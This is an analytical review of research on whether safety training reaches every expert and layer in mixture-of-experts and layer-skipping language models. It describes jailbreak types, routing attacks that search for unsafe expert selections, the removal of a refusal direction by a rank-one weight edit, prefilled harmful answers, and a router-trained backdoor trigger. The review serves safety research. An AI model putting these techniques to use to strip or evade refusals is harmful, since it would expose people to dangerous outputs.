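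After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless answers 98% to 100% of the time, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so every time. But the repair often worked only for the jailbreak used in training. After training on persuasive rewriting alone, Qwen3 gave harmless answers to all of the persuasive prompts, but to only 6% of the nested stories and none of the scrambled requests.

The second phase, which trains the router, is a kind of rerouting, so it offers a rough check on the shortcut hypothesis. Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE with each phase on its own. With only the expert phase, harmlessness on the jailbreak used in training was between 88% and 100%. With only the router phase, it was 18% for scrambled text and 8% for nested stories, below the original model's 47% and 10%. So routing a jailbroken prompt like a refused one did not make the model refuse it. A router trained directly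 on refusals might do better, as Hashemzadeh and colleagues' routers did. But the result counts against the idea that OLMoE already had a set of safe experts and only needed to route prompts to them.

### Were these the experts at fault?

Liang and colleagues present two tests as evidence that they found the right experts. To test necessity, they restored the selected experts' original weights in the RASA model, and harmlessness fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. To test sufficiency, they put only the repaired experts into the original model, and harmlessness rose from 10% to 74%.

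Both tests show that most of RASA's benefit came from the changes to the experts, and some from the retrained routers. They don't show that the selected experts caused the problem. RASA had trained only those experts, so undoing their training was bound to undo much of the benefit. It had never trained most of the randomly chosen experts, so restoring those experts' original weights changed nothing. One would expect a figure near 92% even if the selection had been arbitrary.

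In a different experiment, Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts instead of the selected ones. OLMoE became just as harmless on the jailbreak used in training, but it refused 22 to 72 percentage points more of the harmless requests. They read this as another case of the shortcut, in which changes to arbitrary experts disturb the routes and produce refusals. A simpler reading is that almost any sizeable group of experts can learn to push the whole model towards refusal, because all their outputs go into the same sum. On either reading, the selection matters mainly for keeping the model useful, and a model can learn to refuse without training reaching the experts that are used most under a jailbreak.

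Liang and colleagues write that RASA updates 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but this figure can only be an average over layers for a single batch. On OLMoE, RASA selects 128 of 1,024 experts per batch, which is 12.5%, or an average of eight per layer. By their count, 86% to 96% of the selected experts are in the first four of the 16 layers, and none are in the last ten.

Over all batches, training selected between 234 and 265 different experts, roughly a quarter of the model. The first four layers have 256 experts in total. At least 200 of those must have been selected at some point, and perhaps nearly all were, so RASA on OLMoE comes close to fine-tuning every expert in the first four layers and little else.

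When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches before ranking the experts, the early concentration disappeared, and each layer contributed between 4 and 12 experts to the top 128. They attribute this to scores in the early layers varying widely from batch to batch. An expert may score very high for one set of jailbreaks and below zero for the next, so its average is unremarkable even though it often ranks near the top in individual batches. This reconciles the two counts, but it makes the selected group look more like a changing sample of the early layers than a fixed set of faulty experts.

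The sets of experts selected for different jailbreaks overlapped by 0.31 to 0.38 (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one), compared with about 0.07 for random sets. But the 0.07 figure assumes random draws from the whole model. Two random sets of 128 experts drawn from the first four layers would overlap by about 0.33. If the selected sets were also concentrated in those layers, different jailbreaks may share little more than a tendency to disturb the early layers.

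The scores seem to contain some real information. Liang and colleagues also ranked experts by integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The two rankings overlapped by 0.58 to 0.66, more than either chance figure. One could separate the effect of the experts from that of the layers by training randomly chosen experts from only the first four layers and measuring how many harmless requests the model then refuses.

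### Are the weak experts the rare ones?

If alignment training misses parts of a model, the experts that rarely run should be the ones that keep their pre-alignment behaviour, because they get little safety training. RASA doesn't test this prediction. It picks experts by how much their use differs between two kinds of prompt, and an expert that runs often can still show a large difference.

The Mixtral result shows that the shortcut doesn't require rarely used experts. Mixtral runs two of its eight experts for each token, so an average expert processes a quarter of all tokens, and measurements show that the load is spread fairly evenly. Safety training is therefore very unlikely to have missed any expert. Yet restoring the old routes did about as much damage as it did in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer.

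Other studies have looked for the experts that refusals depend on. In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared expert use on three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, jailbroken versions of them, and harmless requests. Because usage counts vary with the prompts sampled, they drew several samples and kept only the experts that were among the most used in all of them. They then divided these experts into two groups. Experts used heavily on both plain and jailbroken harmful requests might recognise harmful content. Those used heavily only on the plain harmful requests, which the models usually refused, might help to produce the refusal.

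To check the first group, Lai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each expert's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These classifiers were more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen experts. For the second group, they measured how often four models refused with those experts switched off. Refusal rates fell by 20 to 22 percentage points, with only two to 12 experts switched off in each model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 experts are 0.2% of the total. Switching off 15 experts chosen without the repeated sampling reduced that model's refusals by only 7 points, so switching off just any frequently used experts doesn't produce the larger drop.

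In the version of their paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, Lai and colleagues also report that adjusting the weights of a few such experts made models refuse jailbroken requests more often.

*SAFEx* selects both groups from the most frequently used experts, so it can show that some of those experts matter for refusals but can't show anything about rarely used ones.

In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) question whether frequency is the right guide. They ran 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts through five models and ranked the experts twice, once by how much more often each expert ran on the harmful prompts and once by a measure of its influence on the model's predictions. They then switched off the top experts from each ranking, testing five group sizes per model, and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts.

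Switching off the influential experts reduced refusals more than switching off the same number of frequent ones in 24 of the 25 comparisons. The exception was the smallest group in Qwen3. In all 25, it also reduced refusals more than the average for switching off random experts. The comparisons aren't independent, since each model supplies five overlapping groups, so the evidence is a consistent pattern in five models.

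The next table lists the results from *SAFEx* beside the largest reduction that Siddiky and colleagues found in each model. The two studies used different prompts, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Frequent experts off (*SAFEx*) | Refusals, % | Influential experts off | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8 to 51.2 | 5 | 58 to 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4 to 65.0 | 31 | 94 to 82 |
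| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2 to 64.4 | 35 | 82 to 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6 to 71.6 | 57 | 94 to 74 |
| OLMoE | not tested | | 21 | 34 to 9 |

The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. Lai and colleagues chose experts by how often they were used and got large effects from a handful of them, while the same approach did little in the other study and even increased refusals in OLMoE. The most likely reason is that the studies compare different prompts. *SAFEx* looks for experts that are used more when a model refuses than when a jailbreak succeeds. Siddiky and colleagues compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, which will also pick out experts for subjects such as weapons or fraud. Their paper's title is a fair warning about comparing harmful and harmless prompts, but it doesn't settle whether choosing by frequency works with the comparison in *SAFEx*.

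The studies also point to experts at different depths. The influential experts were about two-thirds of the way through the models on average, compared with halfway for the frequent ones, while RASA's selections in OLMoE were nearly all in the first quarter. Depth doesn't explain the advantage of the influential experts. When Siddiky and colleagues took the same number of frequent experts from each layer, the influential ones still did better in 23 of 25 comparisons and tied in the other two. Possibly early layers respond to the unusual wording of a jailbreak and later layers help form the refusal, but none of these studies tests that directly.

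In each model, the largest group of influential experts made up only 0.9% to 4.3% of all experts but handled about 5% of the routing on harmful prompts. Its average member was therefore used more often than it would have been under even routing, from about 1.2 times as often in Mixtral to more than 5 times as often in Qwen3.

The models used much the same experts for harmful and harmless prompts. In every model, between four and seven of the ten experts used most on harmful prompts were also among the ten used most on harmless ones, and the overall difference in use was small (0.007 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1). The models used slightly fewer experts for harmful prompts, as Sun and colleagues also found. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found that a request's route depends much more on its topic than on whether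 it is harmful.

A model can therefore use an expert often on general text but rarely during safety training, if the safety data leaves out that expert's topic. Counting the expert's use on general text would not reveal this.

### Evidence from experts that run less

Running fewer experts per token than in training can speed up an MoE model. The program drops the selected experts with the lowest router weights. If experts that the router favours less were also less aligned, dropping them should make a model safer.

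Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tried this on nine models. For seven of them, the main test kept about two-thirds of the selected experts and used harmful requests with added text telling the model not to refuse. The unsafe-response rate rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It fell by 5.3 points in Moonlight and 4.2 in Qwen3, and didn't change significantly in the other two. MMLU scores fell by less than two points in the three models that became less safe, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

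Part of the explanation is how the models weight their experts. In the example from the first section, two selected experts have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If the model doesn't rescale the weights, dropping the second expert reduces the total from 0.8 to 0.5, so the combined output of the routed experts counts for less. None of the three models that became less safe rescales the weights. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues dropped the experts but restored the total weight, the unsafe-response rate rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. When they reduced the total weight but kept all the experts, it rose in all three.

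The routed experts in these models seem to collectively promote refusal, since reducing their influence made refusals rarer. That would be surprising if most of them had kept a tendency to comply. But an expert with a low weight for one token may have a high weight for the next, so the experiment doesn't isolate experts that rarely run on any input.

Liang and colleagues' test imposed the old routes only while the model read the prompt. *SafeStart* supports that choice, because most of the damage it reports arose at that stage or at the first token of the answer. When the three models ran all the experts for the prompt and the first token, and fewer afterwards, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. But in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added later, the first token didn't account for the change.

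Shared experts process every token of the safety training, so if safety built up with exposure, they should contain far more of it than routed experts. Meng and colleagues found that, relative to their size, the shared experts in four models had somewhat fewer "safety neurons" than the routed ones, with ratios from 0.63 to 0.89. This evidence is indirect, because they identify safety neurons by comparing activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and a neuron may respond to harmful content as a result of pretraining. Still, it doesn't support a simple link between the number of training tokens and safety.

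### Concentrated safety and untrained experts

*SAFEx* and *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* are evidence that a model's safe behaviour is concentrated in a few experts. This is easy to confuse with a separate claim, that experts rarely used in safety training keep their pre-alignment behaviour. Neither paper shows that safety training leaves much of a model untouched, though both have been read that way. If refusals fall when an expert is turned off, that expert was helping the model refuse, so training did not leave it compliant. Turning it off reveals little about the thousands of other experts.

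Experts that don't contribute to refusal might be harmless. Suppose a layer runs eight experts, where one makes refusal much more likely and the other seven have no effect on it. Safety is then as concentrated as it can be, but the layer works well as long as that one expert runs. The concern is an expert that makes compliance more likely and runs when a prompt is routed away from the usual experts. Finding a few experts that are crucial to refusal also doesn't show that alignment training created them, because base models refuse some requests too.

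Post-training may well increase the number of experts that rarely run. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after several kinds of further training for mathematics. All of them concentrated the work on fewer experts, reinforcement learning most of all, and the standard methods left several times more experts that never ran on the mathematics tests. *A Stronger Teacher Within* doesn't address whether those experts would respond badly to a harmful request on another subject.

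A direct test of the second claim would sort experts by how many safety-training tokens updated them, then compare the model's responses to harmful requests that naturally pass through the least-trained experts with its responses to similar requests that pass through the most-trained ones. None of the studies above does this. Sun and colleagues come closest by testing the safety of their MESA method under altered routing.

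A version of this experiment that needs less compute is possible for models such as OLMoE, whose developers publish the weights from before and after alignment training. One could put the earlier weights back into the least-trained experts and, separately, into an equal number of well-trained ones in the same layers. If training had missed the first group, restoring their earlier weights should hardly change the model's answers, even to harmful requests that use those experts heavily. That would confirm that these experts had not changed. To find out whether they are also unsafe, one would have to give them the weights of safety-trained experts, or train them further on refusals, and see whether the answers to those requests improve.

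## Does safety learned on some pathways carry over to others?

An expert that safety training never updated may still be safe, because it processes the output of attention layers and shared experts, which every safety example updates. If training has taught the attention layers to mark a request as one to refuse, experts that have never processed a refusal also receive that mark.

The mark would be in the residual stream, the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes through the model. Each part of each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Routes differ in what they add, but they all add to the same stream. Suppose there is a direction in the stream, written as a vector $\hat r$ of length one, and the model refuses when the stream contains enough of it. The amount after the last layer is

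$$\hat r\cdot h = \hat r\cdot e + \sum_l \hat r\cdot A_l + \sum_l \hat r\cdot S_l + \sum_l\sum_i g_{i,l}\,\hat r\cdot E_{i,l}$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting representation, $A_l$ and $S_l$ are what the attention and the shared experts add in layer $l$, and $E_{i,l}$ is the output of routed expert $i$, multiplied by the router's weight $g_{i,l}$.

Suppose the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. If the parts that always run contribute 6, and no selection of routed experts can subtract more than 1, the model refuses on every route, including routes that training never used. If those parts contribute only 2, the routed experts have to add more than 2, and on some routes they may not. The sum is a simplification, since each layer's output depends on what earlier layers added. But it shows that the argument holds only if refusal depends on something like a single direction and most of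 the total comes from parts that always run.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. All 13 are dense, meaning they use every weight on every token. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each set, they averaged the residual stream at every layer and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction for each layer and position, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate instructions without changing much else.

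To remove the direction $\hat r$ from a stream $x$, they computed $x' = x - \hat r(\hat r\cdot x)$. If the stream contains 5 units of the direction, this subtracts those 5 units and leaves the rest unchanged. With the direction removed at every layer, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

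Later studies found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

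*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a jailbroken model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A pathway could therefore pass on the recognition of harm but lack the step that turns it into a refusal.

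In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) extended the method to OLMoE, Mixtral-8x7B and gpt-oss-20B. Subtracting a single direction from the full stream made these models answer 65% to 95% of harmful requests, even though their tokens took many different routes, as we would expect from the shared-stream argument.

Marbut and colleagues also computed directions from the output of one expert at a time, forcing the router to run every expert on every token. A single expert's direction recovered 78% of the full effect on average when they could choose its layer and token position freely, and 54% at the layer and position that worked best for the full stream. These percentages compare attack success rates, so they don't measure the routed experts' share of the sum. An expert's output also depends on its input, so if the attention layers have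 already marked a request as harmful, even an untrained expert will respond to it differently.

The *SafeStart* experiments are better evidence that, in some models, the routed experts supply part of the refusal themselves.

### Refusal under altered routing

Sun and colleagues tested carry-over more directly. They trained copies of DeepSeek-V2-Lite by several methods and attacked each copy with F-SOUR, which goes through the text token by token and tries different expert selections in every layer. The table also gives each model's safety under normal routing, measured on the set of jailbreaks where the original model did worst, and its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

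| Training | Routing attack succeeds, % | Safe answers to jailbreaks, normal routing, % | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | – | 43.4 | 56 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.00 | 77.7 | 16 |
| Preference training (Stair-DPO) | 0.00 | 83.6 | 16 |
| MESA | 0.00 | 90.9 | 66 |
| *SAFEx* | 15.38 | 64.0 | 63 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 22.73 | 44.1 | 59 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference training don't account for routing, but the attack never succeeded against either model. The 30,000 training examples could have covered only a tiny fraction of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's possible routes, so safety carried over to routes that training had never used.

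The result is good evidence about new combinations of trained experts, but weak evidence that safety carries over to experts that training never used. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 500 steps of 256 examples, about four passes through the data, and half the data concerned safety, so nearly every expert probably received many updates from safety examples.

Damage to the models may partly explain why the attack failed, since a model whose GSM8K math score has fallen from 56% to 16% might fail to give a useful harmful answer on any route. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also failed against MESA, which improved the score.

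Sun and colleagues suggest that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, can make a model more vulnerable to routing attacks. A simpler explanation is that GRPO barely improved the DeepSeek model's safety. The share of safe answers to jailbreaks rose only from 43.4% to 44.1%. The learning rate was a twentieth of the one for supervised fine-tuning, and they tested the model after 90 steps. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO raised the same measure from 75.3% to 94.4%. The 22.73% may therefore be close to the original DeepSeek model's rate, which the comparison leaves out.

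The samples were probably small, too. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, which has 100, but 100 requests can't produce a rate of 22.73% or 15.38%. The simplest fractions that fit are 5 out of 22 and 2 out of 13. If a rate of 0.00% came from 22 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liang and colleagues, whose fully fine-tuned OLMoE scored about 40 points lower on harmlessness when it processed jailbreaks through its old routes. A search for bad routes should be the harsher test, so the choice of routes probably doesn't explain the difference. The prompts are one possible explanation. JailbreakBench consists of plain harmful requests, which the attention layers may detect without much help from the experts, whereas Liang and colleagues used disguised requests.

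The models also differ in whether they have shared experts. Meng and colleagues list the DeepSeek-V2 family among those that do, and none of Liang and colleagues' three models has any. Altered routing therefore leaves part of every expert layer in place in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but can replace the whole layer in OLMoE.

Finally, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while Sun and colleagues mainly used Octopus-SEval-14B. Altered routing can produce garbled text, and judges may disagree about whether garbled text is harmless. The choice of measure could also matter for Fang's (2026) result in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"). When Fang made Qwen3-30B-A3B use randomly chosen experts, its refusals fell from 100% to 8.4%, and Fang concludes that the model's safety is in its routing. But random experts probably also make the model's answers incoherent, which would lower the refusal rate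 without helping an attacker.

To settle this, one could train OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the same data, then test both with plain and disguised requests under old, searched and random routes. The same judge would score every answer as harmful, refused or incoherent. If failures occurred mainly with disguised requests, the prompts would explain the conflict. If they occurred mainly in OLMoE, DeepSeek's shared experts would be the likely reason, and restoring the old weights in those experts alone would test this.

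The same setup could test experts that training missed. The researchers would freeze a random half of the routed experts in each layer during safety training and then force harmful requests through the frozen half. As a control, they would force the same requests through an equal number of trained experts.

Liang and colleagues also found a case where safety carried over to new requests but not to new wordings. They repaired OLMoE with one kind of jailbreak at a time, then tested it on a separate collection of harmful requests. When the test requests used the same jailbreak as the training, the share of harmless answers rose from 20–25% to 96–100%. With the other two jailbreaks, it stayed between 18% and 55%. Routes depend heavily on topic, so the repair presumably worked on some routes that training had not used, although the two collections probably cover similar kinds of harm.

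A shared stream also doesn't prevent the router from bringing out different behaviour on particular inputs. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes an experiment in which researchers froze OLMoE's experts and trained only its routers on contaminated data. The model then showed an unwanted behaviour on about 99.8% of inputs containing a trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs held up. That rate dropped when the researchers disabled the expert most associated with the trigger in each layer.

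### How far harmful training spreads

Researchers have studied carry-over more closely for harmful training than for safety training. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) covers gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B after fine-tuning on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. It reports that misalignment spread less in sparser models, which run a smaller share of their experts on each token.

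One possible reason is that sparser models keep their features more separate. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue that models store features in overlapping directions, so training that strengthens one feature also strengthens nearby features, including harmful ones. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found less of this overlap in MoE models that use a smaller share of their experts.

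If safety training behaves the same way, then in sparser models refusals learned on some topics would spread less to others, and gaps in training would matter more. But the 2025 study measured the spread of harm, and safety may spread differently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn a harmful task narrowly, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Refusing harmful requests in general may likewise be easier to learn than refusing them only on certain topics.

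Much of the spread may occur outside the experts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned separately on different harmful data. Of the five attention heads (parallel units in an attention layer) most involved in the misalignment, three were in the same locations in every model. In an MoE model, the heads run on every token, so training that works through them would affect every route.

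Very different inputs can also use the same experts. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that four MoE models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, use language-independent parameters in their middle layers, much as dense models do. Refusal training in English would therefore update some of the experts that process other languages.

The link with sparsity is uncertain, since it rests on three models that differ in many other ways. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both large MoE models, became misaligned both times. Qwen3-235B is exactly as sparse as Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose base version became misaligned in one of two runs, so sparsity can't explain the difference between them. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture.

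Researchers even disagree about whether model size matters. In a LessWrong post on work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports that the choice of optimiser strongly affects emergent misalignment, while model size and family have little effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured misalignment rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge and threshold used. Predictions about safety training therefore shouldn't rely heavily on the sparsity result.

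### Dense models, where every weight runs

Alignment training can leave much of a model's pre-alignment behaviour in place, even in a dense model, where every safety example exercises every weight. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of aligned models with those of their base versions on harmful answers, and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

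The researchers then began the base Llama-2-7B model's answers to harmful requests with a few words of refusal. The model usually went on to refuse, so alignment training had to change little more than the opening. The aligned model refused nearly every harmful request when it wrote its own opening, but when the researchers supplied the first ten or so tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give one about half the time.

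One possible explanation is that refusals in the training data come at the start of the answer, so training exercises all the weights but rarely requires the model to turn back from a harmful opening. When Qi and colleagues added examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded far less often.

Undoing alignment can take only a small change to the weights. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal permanently by editing each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

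$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W$$

This rank-one change, the simplest kind of change to a matrix, removes the refusal direction from the matrix's output. On another set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79% of the time. The edited Llama-2 7B did so 23% of the time with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 80% without it. In the largest model of each family, scores on the MMLU exam changed by at most 1.4 points.

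Arditi and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to be less toxic and found that rescaling a small number of weights undid the effect. Both results show that the abilities needed for the old behaviour were still there after training. They don't prove that training had changed little, because a small edit can disable a large mechanism.

A part of the model can also be active throughout training and still end up working against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, a small share of the attention heads makes refusal of harmful prompts less likely. Jailbreaks can also exploit heads that favour refusal. Arditi and colleagues examined one jailbreak, a string of text added to the end of a request, in a small Qwen model. The added text drew the attention of the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction away from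 the request and towards itself. Activation along that direction then fell to about the level for harmless instructions. A successful jailbreak against an MoE model is therefore not by itself evidence of an untrained expert.

The available comparisons don't show that MoE models are generally less safe than dense ones, as they should be if missed pathways were the main cause of unsafe answers. Fang compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. An automated jailbreak method succeeded 20% of the time against the MoE model and 44% against the dense one. But the MoE model has far more weights in total, which may be why it did better. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-RBench*, found small MoE and dense models about equally safe, but they had removed the safety examples from the training data, so their result is weak evidence on whether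 safety training misses some pathways.

Dense models show that using a part of a model in training is not enough to make that part safe. A whole route can be safe without having been used in training, since no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of routes and models still refuse on new ones. It is less certain that this holds for a single expert. Meng and colleagues made models safer without changing the routed experts, but those experts had already been through the models' original alignment training. How an expert that missed all of that training would behave probably depends on how strongly the rest of the model favours refusal, and a disguised request can weaken that tendency.

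## Is a model still safe when it skips layers or exits early?

In an MoE model, the router runs during alignment training, so the training covers at least some of the routes that later requests will take. Layer skipping is usually added after alignment training. Engineers take a chat model that learned to refuse with every layer running and add a router that lets tokens skip some layers. FlexiDepth, for instance, allows 65,536 patterns of skipped layers per token, but the underlying model's alignment training used only the pattern with no skips.

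### How a token skips a layer

Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, built FlexiDepth by adding a small router and a small adapter to each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each token, the router computes a gate value *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is above a threshold *τ*, the layer runs. Otherwise the adapter, a feed-forward network with a sixteenth of the usual width, takes its place. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the token's representation *x* becomes

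$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \mathrm{Attn}(x) + g\,\mathrm{FFN}\big(x+\mathrm{Attn}(x)\big) & \text{if } g > \tau \\ x + (1-g)\,\mathrm{Adapter}(x) & \text{if } g \le \tau \end{cases}$$

If the threshold were 0.5, a token with a gate value of 0.9 would go through the whole layer and receive 0.9 times the feed-forward output. A token with a gate value of 0.2 would receive 0.8 times the adapter's output and no attention output. The layer still computes that token's keys and values so that later tokens can attend to it.

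Luo and colleagues froze Llama's weights and trained only the routers and adapters on Tulu-v2, a general instruction dataset. They used the ordinary next-token loss plus a penalty on the square of each token's summed gate values, which is largest for tokens that use many layers. The resulting model skipped about eight of its 32 layers while generating text and kept its average benchmark score. It used about 22 layers per token when copying a paragraph and about 30 when continuing one.

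Luo, Wang and Yan's *DiffSkip* (2025) describes a narrower design in which attention always runs and tokens can skip only the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model. The router's input is the change attention has just made to the token, because this tends to resemble the change the feed-forward network would make next.

### Refusals with layers missing

Li and Harris tested both systems against the full-depth Llama model. An automatic judge, WildGuard, scored every complete response. SafeDepth, in the last column, is their own system.

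| Measure, % | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 | 31.25 | 30.21 |
| Unsafe: HarmBench | 3.77 | 11.95 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
| Unsafe: HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00 | 55.44 | 45.56 | 25.25 |
| Unsafe: JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50 | 41.00 | 34.50 | 21.00 |
| Unsafe: StrongREJECT | 0.32 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| Refused: harmless WildJailbreak requests | 21.88 | 5.47 | 7.81 | 8.59 |
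| Refused: harmless XSTest questions | 4.40 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 4.00 |

The WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with a set of 96 prompts, so full-depth Llama gave 8 unsafe answers and FlexiDepth gave 40. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the increase in unsafe answers came from disguised requests. On HarmBench, FlexiDepth's rate of unsafe answers rose by 8 percentage points for requests without a jailbreak and by 46 points for requests with one. The layer-skipping models also refused more of the harmless XSTest questions, so they had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

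### Is skipping the cause?

Both systems add routers and adapters to Llama and train them on new data, and that training alone might have weakened refusals. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Li and Harris found higher unsafe-response rates in two systems, ARM and Plan-and-Budget, that adjust how much a model reasons without skipping any layers. On StrongREJECT, ARM's rate was 89.8%, compared with 38.7% for its reference model, and Plan-and-Budget's was 21.3%, compared with 1.6% for its reference model.

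Li and Harris ran a good control for FlexiDepth. They left the trained model unchanged but made it run the layers it would have skipped, either while processing the prompt, while generating the answer, or throughout.

| When all layers run | WildJailbreak, unsafe % | HarmBench, unsafe % | XSTest, refused % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the router selects them | 41.67 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
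| While writing the answer | 36.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| Throughout | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

With every layer running, the model gave unsafe responses at about the same rate as the original Llama. The further training had therefore left its ability to refuse in place, as expected when the original weights are frozen. The comparison is flawed because the first row probably used a different sample from the others. Rates of 9.6%, 36.4% and 7.6% can't come from 96 prompts, though they would fit 250. A different sample is very unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the exact drop is uncertain.

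The control doesn't separate the loss of a layer from the effect of the adapter that replaces it. Removing the adapters doesn't solve this, because the model stops working without them. When Li and Harris removed them from SafeDepth, its score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 67% to 4%. One could instead train FlexiDepth's adapters to reproduce the full layers' outputs on harmful requests. If refusals came back, the problem would have been that the adapters' original training covered only general instructions. If they didn't, a small adapter probably can't do what the full layer does.

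The evidence on DiffSkip is weaker, because Li and Harris report no such control for it and because it fell into repetitive loops in 91.67% of its WildJailbreak responses. Those responses averaged 1,022 tokens against a limit of 1,024, which gives the judge more text in which to find something harmful. But a looping response can still contain a sensible answer. DiffSkip also looped on 95% of the GSM8K problems and still got 63% of them right, compared with 70% for full-depth Llama, so it seems to answer and then fail to stop.

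FlexiDepth looped in only about 4% of its WildJailbreak responses, so loops can't explain its 40 unsafe answers. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) describes a milder writing problem in a version that ran 89% of its layers on average. When asked how to wrap a present, that version repeated the steps for cutting and taping the paper.

Li and Harris also tested ShortGPT and LaCo, two methods that permanently reduce the model to 24 layers. We can learn little about safety from the results. The ShortGPT model solved 2% of the GSM8K problems. WildGuard classified 73% of its StrongREJECT responses as unsafe and 77% of its XSTest responses as refusals, which looks more like WildGuard misclassifying broken text than like a model that both complies and refuses.

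### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Most of FlexiDepth's loss of safety came from skipping layers while it read the prompt. Running all the layers for the prompt alone brought the WildJailbreak rate down to 9.6%, whereas running them all only for the answer left it at 36.4%. *SafeStart* found much the same when it reduced the number of experts in MoE models. However, restoring FlexiDepth's layers only for the prompt raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions to 27.6%. Restoring them for the answer as well brought that rate down to 7.2%.

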